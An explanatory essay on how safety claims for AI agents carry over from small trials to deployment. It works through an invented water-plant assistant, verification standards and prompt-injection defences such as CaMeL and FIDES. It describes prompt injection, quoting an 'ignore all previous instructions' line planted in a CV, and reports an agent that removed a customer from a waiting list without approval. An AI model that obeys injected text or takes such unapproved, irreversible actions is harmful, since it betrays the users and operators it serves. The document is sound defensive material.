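# Carrying safety and security evidence from a small proof of concept to a larger deployment

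## What a small test shows and what a deployment changes

A proof of concept is a small trial meant to show that a design can work, under narrower conditions than those of its intended use. A deployment is the system in real use, with its actual data, models, users and equipment. For AI systems that can act, such as assistants that send mail, change records or operate machinery, the two often differ greatly. The trial may have one input, one model and simulated equipment, while the deployment has many inputs, several models and machinery that can do damage. Some results of the trial apply to the deployment unchanged, some can be relied on only after someone rechecks an assumption, and some need a new measurement.

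Starting small is ordinary good practice. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, advises operators of critical infrastructure to try an AI system first on infrastructure made for testing, then on more realistic non-production systems with some real hardware attached, and finally in production. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies, recommends a phased deployment in which access and autonomy grow step by step. At each step, someone has to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

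A claim is a statement about the system that somebody wants to rely on. Evidence is whatever supports it, such as test logs, measurements, an analysis of the design or a mathematical proof. An assumption is a condition that the argument needs but does not establish. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a fixed wording that keeps these apart. With this wording, testers report that the system showed a certain property in the scenarios they ran, and they specify the test environment, the assumptions, the way of measuring and the uncertainty. They state the claim about the deployment separately, and the observations support it only as far as the assumptions justify.

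Their list of assumptions has six entries:

- fidelity: how well the test reproduces equipment, timing and networks;
- coverage: which events and which attackers it included;
- observability: what the monitors could not see;
- containment: how much harm the test itself could do;
- transfer: why the observations should extend to the target setting;
- governance: who reviews the record, and how it enters a decision.

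A gap in any one of these can make a deployment claim fail, because a claim's rating under the framework can be no higher than that of its weakest necessary evidence.

A source is any channel from which the system reads data: a mailbox, a web page, a sensor or another program. An actuator is a device or interface the system uses to change the world, such as a valve, a motor or a live account. Plant engineers use the word more narrowly, and CISA lists actuators with sensors among the field devices that touch the physical process. An enforcement point is a component outside the model that every action must pass through and that can block it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to conventional computer security, where robust systems rely on deterministic checks, which give the same answer to the same request every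 time. A language model lacks this consistency because random sampling can produce different outputs from the same prompt.

### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text in the data a model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. In an example from *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), an employer's system asks a model to summarise a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses from a CV. The candidate has added a line to the CV telling the model to ignore all previous instructions and report that this candidate is the best fit. The model receives both the employer's request and the candidate's line as text, and may follow either.

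*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes direct injection, where a user types the malicious text, from indirect injection, where the system retrieves it from a web page, document or tool output. Greshake, Endres and colleagues described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), when researchers assumed that the attacker would be the person typing. In their attacks, the attacker planted text where the application was likely to retrieve it, without interacting with the application directly.

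Developers have several partial remedies: detectors for injected text, training that gives instructions priority over data, and markers that show the model which part is data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that all of these try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". In SQL injection, an older attack, a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop it by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. A language model has no equally firm separation, and ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the centre's view that prompt injection may never be mitigated as completely. The centre suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component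 that an outsider can talk into misusing its authority.

How much this matters for a given system depends on its threat model, which describes who might attack, how and why. Singh and colleagues break a threat down into an actor (with a goal, knowledge and capabilities), a path, the boundary it crosses, the component attacked and the impact. They also want a record of the control that should stop the attack and the remaining risk.

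### The water-plant assistant

This example and its numbers are invented. Engineers at a water plant build an assistant around a language model. The assistant reads messages that staff and contractors send to a mailbox, and when a message calls for water, it proposes opening a valve that fills a tank. An operator approves or rejects the proposal on a screen. Each run begins with a message and ends with at most one valve action. In the proof of concept, the assistant completes 3,000 runs without an unsafe action.

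| | Proof of concept | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | one mailbox | up to 20, of several sorts |
| Models | one | three |
| Activity | 3,000 runs in total | 200 actions a day |
| Valve | simulated | real, filling a 100-litre tank |

At one action per run, the deployment equals the whole volume of the test in 15 days.

The test has a simple threat model. The actor is an outsider who can send mail to the plant but has no account on its network. The path runs from a message through the model to a valve command, across the boundary between outside text and plant equipment. The impact is water in the wrong place. After the test the engineers make four claims:

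1. Text from outsiders cannot move the valve without an operator's approval.
2. The model recognises misleading instructions in 98% of test cases.
3. The tank never overflows.
4. The operator reads each approval request with care.

All four are consistent with the 3,000 runs, and a project report could print them all under "results", but each covers a different range of cases.

### Structural and scope-dependent properties

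A structural property follows from how the engineers built the system. It covers every input and every behaviour of the untrusted parts, as long as the stated assumptions hold. With A for the assumptions, x for an input and m for whatever the model does with it, the form is:

*If A holds, then P holds for all x and all m.*

A scope-dependent property is one that somebody measured under particular conditions, and its value may change when those conditions change. Its form is a rate:

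*Under conditions c, P holds in a share p of the cases in collection D.*

The conditions c include the model version, its instructions and the sort of source it reads. Once c or D changes, p is unknown until somebody measures it again, though it may turn out to be the same. (Safety standards draw a related line between proving a requirement and demonstrating it.)

Claim 1 can be structural. Suppose the valve's controller opens the valve only for a command that carries an approval code, and only the operator's console issues codes, each good for one command. The controller is then an enforcement point. Without a code the valve stays shut, even if a message completely deceives the model, and whatever the model requests. This argument applies to any message and any model, provided that the controller works as designed, no other route leads to the valve, outsiders can't steal or forge a code,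 and the assistant can't press the approval button itself. If any of these conditions fails, the claim loses its support, no matter how many earlier runs went well.

The same sentence can describe a much weaker guarantee if the developers only train or instruct the model to ask before it moves the valve, because the model itself is then the barrier. Christodorescu and colleagues call such a guarantee "inherently conditional and statistical", since its probability of holding depends on the inputs and the surrounding context. The log of 3,000 clean runs could look identical under both designs, so an assessor has to examine the design to know which kind of claim 1 the plant has.

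Claim 2 can only be scope-dependent, because it covers a collection of test cases that reflects the tricks its writer knew. Two in every hundred cases got past the model. An outsider who can keep sending messages isn't limited to those tricks and will look for whatever works. Christodorescu and colleagues note that even if a monitor correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. Repeating the same cases might not give exactly 98% either, because, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes, identical prompts can lead to different actions when the model's sampling, context or environment varies. A perfect score on a larger collection would still be a rate on that collection. The measurement is still useful, since a model that catches most misleading messages sends fewer bad proposals to the operator. The Frontier Model Forum recommends such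 probabilistic controls as a complement to deterministic ones and warns against relying on detection alone.

Claim 3 is worded like a structural property because "never" covers every case, and part of the claim can be one. If the controller refuses any fill larger than the free space indicated by the level sensor, then at a reading of 90 litres in the 100-litre tank it allows at most 10, whatever the model requests. But whether the tank overflows depends on the true level. If the sensor reads five litres low, the tank already holds 95, and a permitted fill of 10 litres would take it to 105. The sensor's error, the flow and the time the valve takes to close are measured quantities that depend on the equipment and conditions. If the simulation has an exact sensor and a valve that closes at once, the 3,000 runs provide no evidence about sensor error or closing time.

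Claim 4 is also a mixture, but part of it depends on a person rather than on the water. Software can hold every command until somebody presses a button, and can display the command itself beside the model's description of it, but it cannot make anyone read them. The Frontier Model Forum raises the concern that approvals which users ignore or passively click through create an illusion of oversight. Claim 1 remains true with a careless operator, since the valve still moves only with approval, but it gives much less protection because an outsider who gets the model to send a plausible request needs only one inattentive click.

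### Changes in number, in kind and in consequence

A deployment can have more of what the test had, add something the test lacked, or have real effects where the test simulated them. The water plant deployment does all three, and it helps to consider them separately because each can undermine different evidence.

A change in number means a second mailbox like the first, more messages, or more hours. The argument for claim 1 covers every message, so it still holds for twenty times as many, provided that the new mailboxes add no route to the valve. The rate in claim 2 may also hold, but the number of failures rises with traffic. If the model caught exactly 98% of misleading messages and 10 arrived each day, it would miss one every five days on average. At 50 a day, it would miss an average of one daily. Claim 4 is the most likely to fail as numbers grow. If all 200 daily actions needed approval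 within one eight-hour shift, the operator would face a request every 2.4 minutes on average. CISA lists operator workload among the risks of AI in industrial plants, because false alarms distract people and can lead to further errors.

A change in kind adds a source or a model unlike those in the test. The 20 sources may include web pages and other programs, and two of the three models are new. The 98% came from one model reading mail, so there is no figure yet for another model, or for the same model reading a web page. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that every component widens the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can get in, and that tools can send arbitrary instructions back to the model. It advises developers to repeat evaluations as tools, models and access change, and to test with and without other agents (AI systems that act through tools). Claim 1 also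 needs a check, because a scheduling program with its own login to the valve controller would break the assumption that no second route exists, even if every model behaved perfectly.

Singh and colleagues consider a similar case involving SWaT, a physical water testbed with real controllers and instruments. Suppose a detector finds attacks well there, and somebody infers that it would protect a different water plant. The testbed can offer strong evidence in several respects, such as observability and network realism. They still rate the inference weak, because the attacks may not represent the access that attackers have at the other plant, and nothing shows that the result transfers. The evidence still supports the narrower claim about how the detector behaved on the recorded plant and attacks. Singh and colleagues are judging a hypothetical set-up and report no new experiment, but their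 reasoning applies directly to citing a mailbox test in support of a web-reading assistant.

The consequences of a fault or an attack can change even when the inputs and the models stay the same. Singh and colleagues describe a delayed software message that may corrupt only a simulated state while the equipment is virtual, but can reach a powered actuator once real hardware is connected. The Frontier Model Forum similarly observes that a prompt injection attack with limited impact inside a tightly restricted agent could leak data or alter systems if the agent had broad access to files and stored credentials. For the water plant, this change affects claim 3 most, because the measured half of that claim now depends on a real sensor and a real valve.

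Real effects can also be permanent, whereas testers can reset a simulated tank. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported a case in which an AI agent removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out a user's request. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. The directorate treats the case as an example of unintended behaviour, in which an agent completes a task in a way that conflicts with what the user meant. A test that checks only whether the task was completed would have counted it as a success.

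The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before anyone notices. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. Under this guidance, the invented assistant might propose a fill, but the controller would enforce the limit that keeps the tank from overflowing.

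## How safety engineering separates proven from demonstrated requirements

Safety engineers usually write down each requirement (a condition the system must satisfy) and decide how to verify it before they start testing. In NASA's systems engineering process, a project needs a verification plan before verification begins, and every requirement should already have acceptance criteria. The water-plant engineers instead ran their trial first and worked out afterwards which claims it supported.

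NASA distinguishes verification, which checks whether a product matches its specification, from validation, which checks whether it is the right product for its users and surroundings. A valve controller could pass verification but fail validation if the specification left out something the plant needs.

NASA's outline for a verification plan includes a requirement verification matrix, which engineers can complete in advance except for the results. One row for the water plant might contain:

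- requirement: the valve stays shut unless a command carries a valid approval code;
- method: analysis of the controller's program, then a test with missing, reused and forged codes;
- acceptance criterion: no movement in any case;
- result: blank until the work is done.

Setting criteria before a test makes it harder to accept weak evidence just because the results look good. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) describes a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, using criteria he set before the run. An AI-generated design program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but there was not enough evidence that they stayed stable when the calculation used a finer mesh, which the plan required. Tan therefore did not count the stress criteria as passed and referred them to engineering judgement. This is a single case,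 run by the person who developed the framework.

### NASA's four methods of verification

| Method | What engineers do | Water-plant example |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | predict from mathematical models, simulations or calculated data whether the design is suitable | work through the controller's program for every kind of command and code |
| Demonstration | use the product to show that it meets a requirement, without gathering detailed data | approve a fill at the console and watch the valve open |
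| Inspection | examine the finished product, or its drawings and records | search the network drawings for a second route to the valve |
| Test | use the product to obtain detailed data under controlled conditions | measure the valve's closing time at several water pressures |

A demonstration in this scheme is a basic confirmation that the product can do something. NASA's example is a pilot performing flight tasks in a cockpit mock-up to show that all the controls are within reach. If the log of the 3,000 runs records only that each one ended without an unsafe action, it is closer to a demonstration than a test, despite the large number of runs. Engineers also use "demonstrated" more loosely for anything shown by operating a system, including NASA's tests. The contrast with "proven" uses this looser sense.

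"Prove" also has a loose sense. NASA writes that verification "proves" that a product conforms to its requirements, whichever of the four methods the engineers used. In this sense, engineers can prove that a safety pin carries a red flag by looking at it. A mathematical proof is only one kind of analysis, which is one of the four methods.

Analysis can also include verification by similarity, in which engineers use evidence about an earlier product to support claims about a new one. Citing a proof of concept in support of a deployment is an argument of this kind. Such arguments are often weak for software. The US National Academies point out that software engineers, unlike makers of physical goods, rarely produce the same artefact twice, so evidence about one software system rarely bears on another.

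NASA verifies and qualifies a design once, however many flight units it builds, as long as the design doesn't change. Qualification tests the design at the extremes of its expected environment. Each unit then gets a smaller set of acceptance checks to show that its workmanship matches the verified design. A second, identical valve controller at the water plant would need only acceptance checks, but changing the controller's program would make it a new design.

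To apply this rule, the engineers have to know what belongs to the design. A new language model is a design change for claim 2, but not for claim 1, which depends on the controller. Adding web pages as a source may leave every component unchanged, but the model would then operate outside the environment in which the engineers measured it.

### How the required strength rises with the stakes

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide an assurance judgement into how safe the system is and how confident the assessors can be in that assessment. A critical aircraft function might need a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. An assessor who is 95% confident expects to be wrong one time in twenty. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that moving from everyday to critical reliability requires different methods of development and justification, not just more effort with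 everyday ones.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electrical and programmable equipment, expresses the first part in four safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL applies to a safety function, such as the limit that keeps the tank from overflowing. The standard has one scale for functions needed at most once a year and another for functions needed more often or continuously.

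| Level | Probability of dangerous failure each time the function must act (at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more often, or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

With 200 actions a day, the overflow limit would probably have to act more than once a year, so the right-hand column would apply. In that column, even SIL 1 requires an average of less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running, while the trial covered the equivalent of 15 days. For SIL 4, the period is about 11,400 years.

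Such rates suit hardware, whose parts fail at random. A software fault is present from the start and takes effect whenever an input triggers it. For software, IEC 61508 therefore links each level to techniques for development and verification. This approach assumes that software developed to a higher level will be less prone to critical failures, as Weaver, McDermid and Kelly point out in *Software Safety Arguments*. They note an earlier paper that questioned the assumption and proposed relying on evidence instead. The National Academies also consider the link between good process and good software too weak to serve as evidence of dependability.

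Civil aviation grades software by the worst effect its failure could have. The levels in DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic for the aircraft, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E, where it would not affect safety. Higher levels require more thorough testing. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program, and at Level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

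Mathematical proof can replace part of this testing. Under the previous version, DO-178B, formal methods (techniques that describe and analyse software mathematically) counted only as an "alternate method". *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) notes that the applicant alone had to convince the certification authority. NASA explains that DO-333, a supplement to the new standard, now lets applicants earn certification credit for formal methods without justifying them as an alternative.

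*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes how Airbus used proof in place of some tests on parts of the software for its A400M, A380 and A350 aircraft. The method departed from DO-178B, so Airbus worked with the certification authorities to have it authorised as an alternative. DO-178C and DO-333 fully support it. An engineer writes a contract for each function, stating the conditions its inputs will meet and the conditions its outputs must meet. Once the engineer has written the code, a tool tries to prove that it fulfils the contract for every permitted input. These proofs replaced the tests of individual functions. Airbus still tested how the parts worked together, because the higher-level requirements were in ordinary language and timing and hardware needed checking. It also analysed the compiled program to make sure that what it had proved about the source code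 still held.

Since measures of test coverage don't apply to a proof, DO-333 replaces them with four activities:

- verify every requirement fully, and justify every assumption;
- check that the requirements specify an output for all input conditions;
- check that no output depends on an input by accident;
- look for code that corresponds to no requirement.

The last activity needs human review or another non-formal analysis, because a practical formal tool would miss some of that code. For the first activity, Moy and Ledinot want all assumptions, such as the range of values from a sensor, to be "known, understood, and justified". The water plant's overflow limit needs an assumption of this kind.

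The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). Evaluators at EAL1 rely on functional testing. EAL4 adds a methodical review of the design, EAL5 and EAL6 require increasingly rigorous semi-formal descriptions, and EAL7 requires a formally verified design along with testing. A higher level means that evaluators examine the developer's claimed security functions more deeply, not that the product has more of them, so a product with few security functions can reach a high level.

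### What nuclear regulators require

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) sets out the shared requirements of eleven regulators and technical support organisations from nine countries. The document mainly addresses the most critical class of nuclear systems and is not a regulation. The task force's members consider its positions still applicable to newer technologies, including machine learning. They use "safety demonstration" to mean all the claims, arguments and evidence that a system is safe, so a demonstration in this sense may contain proofs.

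Their chapter on safety demonstration requires, among other things, that:

- the plant operator and the regulator agree a plan at the beginning of the project, covering the types of evidence, when each will be ready and what it contributes;
- the plan considers evidence about the development process, the product and the competence of the staff;
- the demonstration takes account of evidence against its claims, such as failed tests;
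- a case built from claims, arguments and evidence includes its basic assumptions precisely and in full;
- the operator keeps the demonstration valid and consistent throughout the system's life.

The regulators also explain why operation alone usually cannot establish safety. A claim that a certain class of unacceptable events will occur less than once in a given number of hours assumes that the class is complete and correctly identified. If nobody thought of contaminated water flowing back through the open valve at the water plant, a test that counts overflows will not reveal the omission, however many runs pass without one. The regulators warn against attempts to "juggle with assumptions" during licensing, meaning reinterpreting hypotheses about the system or its environment to support unfounded claims.

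In their chapter on formal methods, they recognise that engineers can use mathematics to show, for instance, that an unsafe state is unreachable, but they describe two limits. Each type of analysis covers only some aspects of a system, and it can establish validity only against a reference, such as another model, which may not capture what safety requires. Engineers who want credit for a formal method must therefore identify the specific evidence it produced, document its limitations, and show that it has worked in a comparable application. They must also make the formal descriptions understandable to all the technical staff. A proof about the valve controller's program could earn credit for how the program handles approval codes, but not for the condition of the valve or the layout of the operator's screen.

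### "Proven" and "demonstrated" as two classes

None of the schemes above divides requirements into "proven" and "demonstrated". The two terms summarise engineering practice rather than a shared scheme, so a project that uses them has to define both. Individual projects do speak of proof for particular requirements. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262*, which concerns a standard for road vehicles, describes software that a tool has "formally proven" to be consistent with formally written requirements. Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, prove that models of a vehicle's components together fulfil its safety requirements. The models then become requirements that engineers still have to verify on the real components.

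Tan's framework for AI in engineering work comes closest to explicitly separating proven from demonstrated requirements. It attaches one of four kinds of evidence to every condition that a guarantee depends on: mathematical proof, empirical data, a recorded decision by an authorised person, or an engineering assumption backed by review and testing. Only a proof "discharges" a condition, while the other three leave it "satisfied with stated evidence". For instance, testing a checking program on many examples supports the claim that the program is correct but does not prove it.

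The framework also shows how differently two guarantees about a checked output can behave. In the first, a deterministic checker admits an output only if it meets a formal specification S. If the checker is sound, then for every valid input:

*admitted ⇒ S holds.*

The error rate among admitted outputs is therefore zero for any mix of valid inputs. In the second, nobody can check S on the spot, so engineers set an acceptance threshold using a sample of labelled cases. The guarantee then has the form:

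*Pr(error among admitted outputs ≤ α, and share admitted ≥ c) ≥ 1 − δ.*

With α = 2%, c = 70% and δ = 5%, the procedure has at least a 95% chance of producing a threshold that admits at least 70% of outputs, with at most 2% of the admitted outputs wrong. Tan limits this guarantee to one population of cases and one version of the AI system. If either changes materially, the engineers have to recalibrate.

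| | Proven | Demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| What it asserts | the property holds in every case of a stated model | the property held, or held at a certain rate, in the cases that testers ran |
| What refutes it | one case where the assumptions hold and the property fails | an error in the record; for a forecast based on it, new results that clearly disagree |
| What it rests on | the proof, and assumptions that connect the model to the real system | the choice of cases, the conditions and the measurement |
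| What growth does to it | it still applies if every assumption still holds | it remains true of the old cases; new conditions need a new measurement |

If a scheduling program gains its own login to the valve controller, the valve may move without approval. This does not refute the proof behind claim 1, because the proof assumed that no second route existed. The proof simply no longer applies to the plant, and for anyone standing beside the valve the result is the same. The record of 3,000 clean runs also stays true after an unsafe action in the deployment. The failure counts only against the forecast that somebody drew from the record. (Standards also use the phrase "proven in use" for a claim based on past operation, which is statistical evidence despite its name.)

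Two recent papers on AI agents show why the classes need definitions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) uses "guarantee" to mean a bound on a probability, and explicitly not a deterministic proof. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compares two sets of defences in 50 scenarios with 12 variants of attack. The first set combined a confirmation gate with a sandbox that restricts the form of actions, and the second combined cautious instructions with a keyword filter. Both reduced the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their goal, to zero, but the first let every legitimate action through while the second blocked them all. In the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a separate test suite, the first set had an attack success rate of 0.5%, against 4.3% without defences. Yin's conclusion that zero is "an outcome, not a guarantee" therefore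 also applies to measurements of architectural defences like the first set. To call such a defence proven, an engineer needs an argument about its design.

### Does "proven" invite overconfidence?

One objection to the labels "proven" and "demonstrated" is that readers will take "proven" to mean "safe". The nuclear regulators report a similar problem with certificates. Developers and even plant operators sometimes assume that a certified device is safe in every application, and the caveats may be in a supporting report that they don't have in front of them.

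The reply is to publish every proof with its assumptions. For claim 1, this means printing its four conditions, including that no other route leads to the valve, beside the word "proven". A reader can then check whether any of these conditions fails at a particular plant. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who valued proofs more for showing people what to doubt than for forcing them to agree.

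This reply deals with assumptions somebody has noticed, but does less about a requirement that was wrong to begin with. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its requirements, even though the industry relies mainly on code review, automated code analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. They attribute the failures to poor validation of the requirements themselves. Before the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, its developers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty sensor, and a perfect proof that the software met its requirements would not have corrected that.

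Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend recording doubts, which they call defeaters, as part of the safety argument. A defeater can target any step, and the developers must either refute it or accept it as a remaining risk before the argument is complete. At the water plant, a reviewer might record "the maintenance laptop can also open the valve" against claim 1, and the engineers would have to answer with evidence from the plant.

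### The four claims of the water plant

| Claim | Class it can reach | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outsiders' text cannot move the valve without approval | proven, under the four conditions | analysis of the controller, inspection for other routes, tests of the installed equipment |
| 2. The model recognises 98% of misleading instructions | demonstrated | test with one model version and one collection of cases |
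| 3. The tank never overflows | proven for the fill limit; demonstrated for the sensor and valve | analysis of the limit, tests of the equipment |
| 4. The operator reads each request with care | proven only for the software that holds the command; demonstrated for the reading | analysis of the software, test with operators |

The table shows the strongest class each claim could reach. Tan separates the kind of assurance a task needs from the task's readiness, which depends on whether the evidence exists yet. The plant's only evidence so far is its 3,000 runs, so claim 1 is at most demonstrated until somebody analyses the controller.

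Engineers can demonstrate Claim 2 but cannot prove it, because nobody has a formal definition of a misleading instruction that covers every message an outsider could write.

For claim 3, a proof can use measured quantities as its assumptions. Suppose tests on a 100-litre tank show that the level sensor reads at most 5 litres low and that at most 2 litres flow in while the valve closes. The engineers then program the controller to keep 7 litres in reserve, so at a reading of 90 litres it allows a fill of 3 litres. The tank may really hold 95 litres, and the fill plus the 2 litres that enter as the valve closes would bring it to exactly 100. The same calculation holds for every reading at which the controller permits a fill, so the engineers can prove that the tank never overflows if the two limits hold and no other water enters. The limits themselves are demonstrated by tests, not proven.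 If the sensor drifts to an error of 8 litres, the proof is still valid, but one of its assumptions is false and the tank can overflow by 3 litres.

Claim 4 involves human approval, which Tan's framework treats as a guarantee of procedure. Approval can ensure that nothing goes ahead without a recorded decision by an authorised person, but not that the decision is right. Tan cites research showing that both novices and experts can become complacent about automation, and that training alone does not prevent the resulting errors. He also cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which an AI system's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not they were correct. This matters at the plant because the model's description appears beside the command. NASA expects verification to represent the human operators properly, including their skills and training.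 The plant would need a test with its own operators, a realistic share of bad proposals and the deployment's workload. A trial with one request every ten minutes would not show how carefully an operator reads when one arrives every 2.4 minutes.

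## Guarantees that come from the architecture

Claim 1 at the water plant can still be true with a new model or many more messages, as long as its four conditions hold, because the valve's controller checks the approval code and not the model's judgement.

A guarantee that comes from the architecture does not depend on trusting the model. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) recommend treating the model as untrusted in AI agents generally. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, but think careful design can keep a system secure even when its model is still vulnerable to prompt injection.

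Testers can simulate the worst case, in which an attacker has already taken over the model, by inserting the malicious tool call directly instead of trying to persuade the model to make it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) did this in an experiment to see whether the enforcement layer would stop the call. The result depends mainly on that layer, so it should change little if the model is replaced with one that is easier to manipulate.

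### The design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. The agent's output should also not create later risks, such as a link that leaks data when somebody opens it. They describe six ways to build such an agent.

| Pattern | Restriction |
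|---|---|
| Action selector | the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results |
| Plan then execute | the model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside data |
| Map-reduce | a separate, restricted model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no |
| Dual LLM | a privileged model plans and uses tools; a quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools |
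| Code then execute | the model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models, and ordinary software runs it |
| Context minimisation | the system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply |

Each pattern gives up some flexibility, and most leave the attacker some influence. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, a fixed plan prevents text hidden in the calendar from adding an action or changing the recipient, but the text can still alter the body of the email. In a map-reduce search for invoices, a malicious file can make the system count it as an invoice, but it can do nothing else.

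The water plant meets the core of the principle because nothing moves without the operator's approval. The engineers could reduce the remaining risk of a misleading proposal by letting the model fill in only a tank number and a volume, so that an outsider cannot use it to send the operator a persuasive explanation.

### One action, step by step

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) follows the code-then-execute pattern. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a related system from Microsoft. Both systems label data, and software outside the model checks the labels before an action.

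Suppose the operator tells the assistant to summarise the morning's messages about the tank and send the summary to the shift manager. One message comes from an outsider and contains a line telling the assistant to open the valve. A system of this kind would proceed as follows:

1. The privileged model makes a plan from the operator's request and the descriptions of the tools. It has not seen any of the messages. In CaMeL the plan is a short Python program that reads the messages, has a quarantined model summarise them and sends the result to the shift manager.
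2. Ordinary software runs the plan. When the mailbox tool returns the messages, the software labels them as untrusted, records who may read them and stores the text in a variable. The privileged model can refer to the variable by name but does not see its contents.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages and writes the summary. The outsider's line may spoil the summary, but this model has no tools and cannot call the valve. The summary inherits the labels of everything that went into it.
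4. Before the message goes out, the enforcement point compares the labels with a policy.
5. If the policy permits the call, the tool runs, and its result gets labels too. Otherwise the software refuses the call.

Labels combine by fixed rules. Anything computed from trusted and untrusted data together is untrusted. For confidentiality, the permitted readers of a combination are those who may read every part of it. If the operator, the manager and an engineer may read one message, and the operator, the manager and a contractor may read another, then:

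*{operator, manager, engineer} ∩ {operator, manager, contractor} = {operator, manager}.*

The summary may go to the manager, while the software would refuse to send it to the engineer.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. A consequential call may proceed only if the call and all its arguments are trusted, and a call that sends data out may proceed only if every recipient is a permitted reader. Developers can relax the first policy for particular arguments. For the summary, they might require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the body.

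The outsider's instruction to open the valve therefore faces two obstacles. The plan contains no valve call, and the first policy would reject any valve call that resulted from the message because it would carry an untrusted label. If the agent used a single model that read the messages itself, only the second obstacle would remain.

The assistant's usual job is harder, because whether to propose a fill depends on what a message contains. FIDES handles such tasks by having the quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the message asks for water, and passing only that answer to the planner. An outsider can make the answer wrong but cannot fit an instruction into it, so a policy may reasonably accept it. At the plant, the worst result would be a false proposal.

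A plan made in advance restricts an attacker only as far as it limits what the agent can do. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, ran CaMeL without its policy checks on simulated banking tasks. In one task, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that read the file and carried out whatever instructions it found there. The attacker succeeded in two runs, and in both the software followed the plan correctly.

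These systems also trust more than the valve controller does. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the language models and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that the attacker controls only data from outside. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) makes a similar assumption about the user, the planner's model and the tools. If the planner's model had a hidden defect or misread the request, it could choose a harmful action from entirely trusted input, and an integrity check would let the action through. A new planning model at the plant would therefore require another look at this assumption, while claim 1 would need none. (The guarantee also does not extend automatically to several such agents that pass messages to each other.)

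### What the restrictions cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. They compared it with a basic agent in which one model plans and reads everything. The figures are the shares of ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
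| Basic agent, policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Without checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. These counts exclude cases that AgentDojo scored as successes but that inspection showed the policy permitted or the software had blocked. Hiding data therefore reduced the number of successful injections even without checks, but only the checks stopped the rest.

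Some of the lost tasks conflict with the policy. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker wants it to do. Other tasks were lost because the model confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

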